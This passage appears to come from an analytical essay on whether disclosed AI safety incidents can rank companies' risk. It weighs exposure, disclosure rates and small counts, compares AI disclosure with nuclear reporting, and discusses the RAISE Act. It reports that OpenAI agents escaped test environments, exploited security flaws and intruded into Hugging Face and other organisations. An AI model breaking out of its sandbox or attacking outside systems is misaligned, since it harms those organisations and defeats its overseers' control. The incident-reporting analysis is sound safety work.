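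CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. An expert panel that knew about these near misses in June would have had a good reason to move the research model up the order.

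However, such signs are easy to recognise after a disaster, and OpenAI's incident is only a case in which the attack happened. To measure how well the signs predict an attack, we would also need to know how often models behaved similarly without a break-in following. The signs would be very strong evidence if one such episode in five led to an attack on another company, but much weaker evidence if only one in 500 did.

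The published account also grew over time. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and added updates on 29 July and 26 August. With the August update, it released a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7–13 July, so their review isn't an independent check on the warning signs from May and June.

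Even the number of incidents is unclear. OpenAI's technical report describes access to other outside organisations besides Hugging Face. An analyst could count one incident, because everything came from the same evaluations, or one for each organisation. The gamma–Poisson calculation assumes independent events, so a count of one is probably more accurate.

Anthropic's models also have a public record, from the AI Security Institute's test that same month. The institute published the number of runs for each model, which makes the test much more useful than a list of incidents alone.

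It would be tempting to add up such disclosures for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google and rank the companies. The expected count for each company is

disclosed incidents = incident rate × exposure × share disclosed.

The public sees only the number of incidents each company discloses. Suppose company X has disclosed six and company Y two. If their exposures could differ by up to a factor of five in either direction, and the shares of incidents they disclose could too, X's incident rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of Y's to 75 times as high. This range doesn't account for chance, which matters a great deal with only eight incidents.

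Exposure differs between companies because those that run more agents, for longer and with more internet access, give them more opportunities to cause harm. Safeguards differ between products, and between a product and the version of it that engineers test. Disclosure depends on how well a company monitors its agents and what it chooses to publish. If Google or Meta had disclosed less than OpenAI, their agents could have been safer, or they could have run fewer dangerous tests, noticed fewer incidents or published less about them. A ranking by disclosed incidents would also make the companies that search most carefully for problems look riskier.

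American nuclear plants have much less freedom over what they report. The law requires them to file reports in a standard format, the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, and penalties are severe. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute, but he warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports because the NRC changed its selection rules and risk models so often. AI companies' disclosures have neither a common format nor stable rules.

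More incident records could become available. Jackson and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Participants in their workshop also wanted legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and an independent body to collect the reports. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

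Rankings of AI systems would benefit most if, with each incident, developers published the system version, the active safeguards and the number of hours the same system had run under the same conditions. They would also need to publish the hours for systems without incidents, because otherwise nobody could tell a safe system from one that has hardly run.
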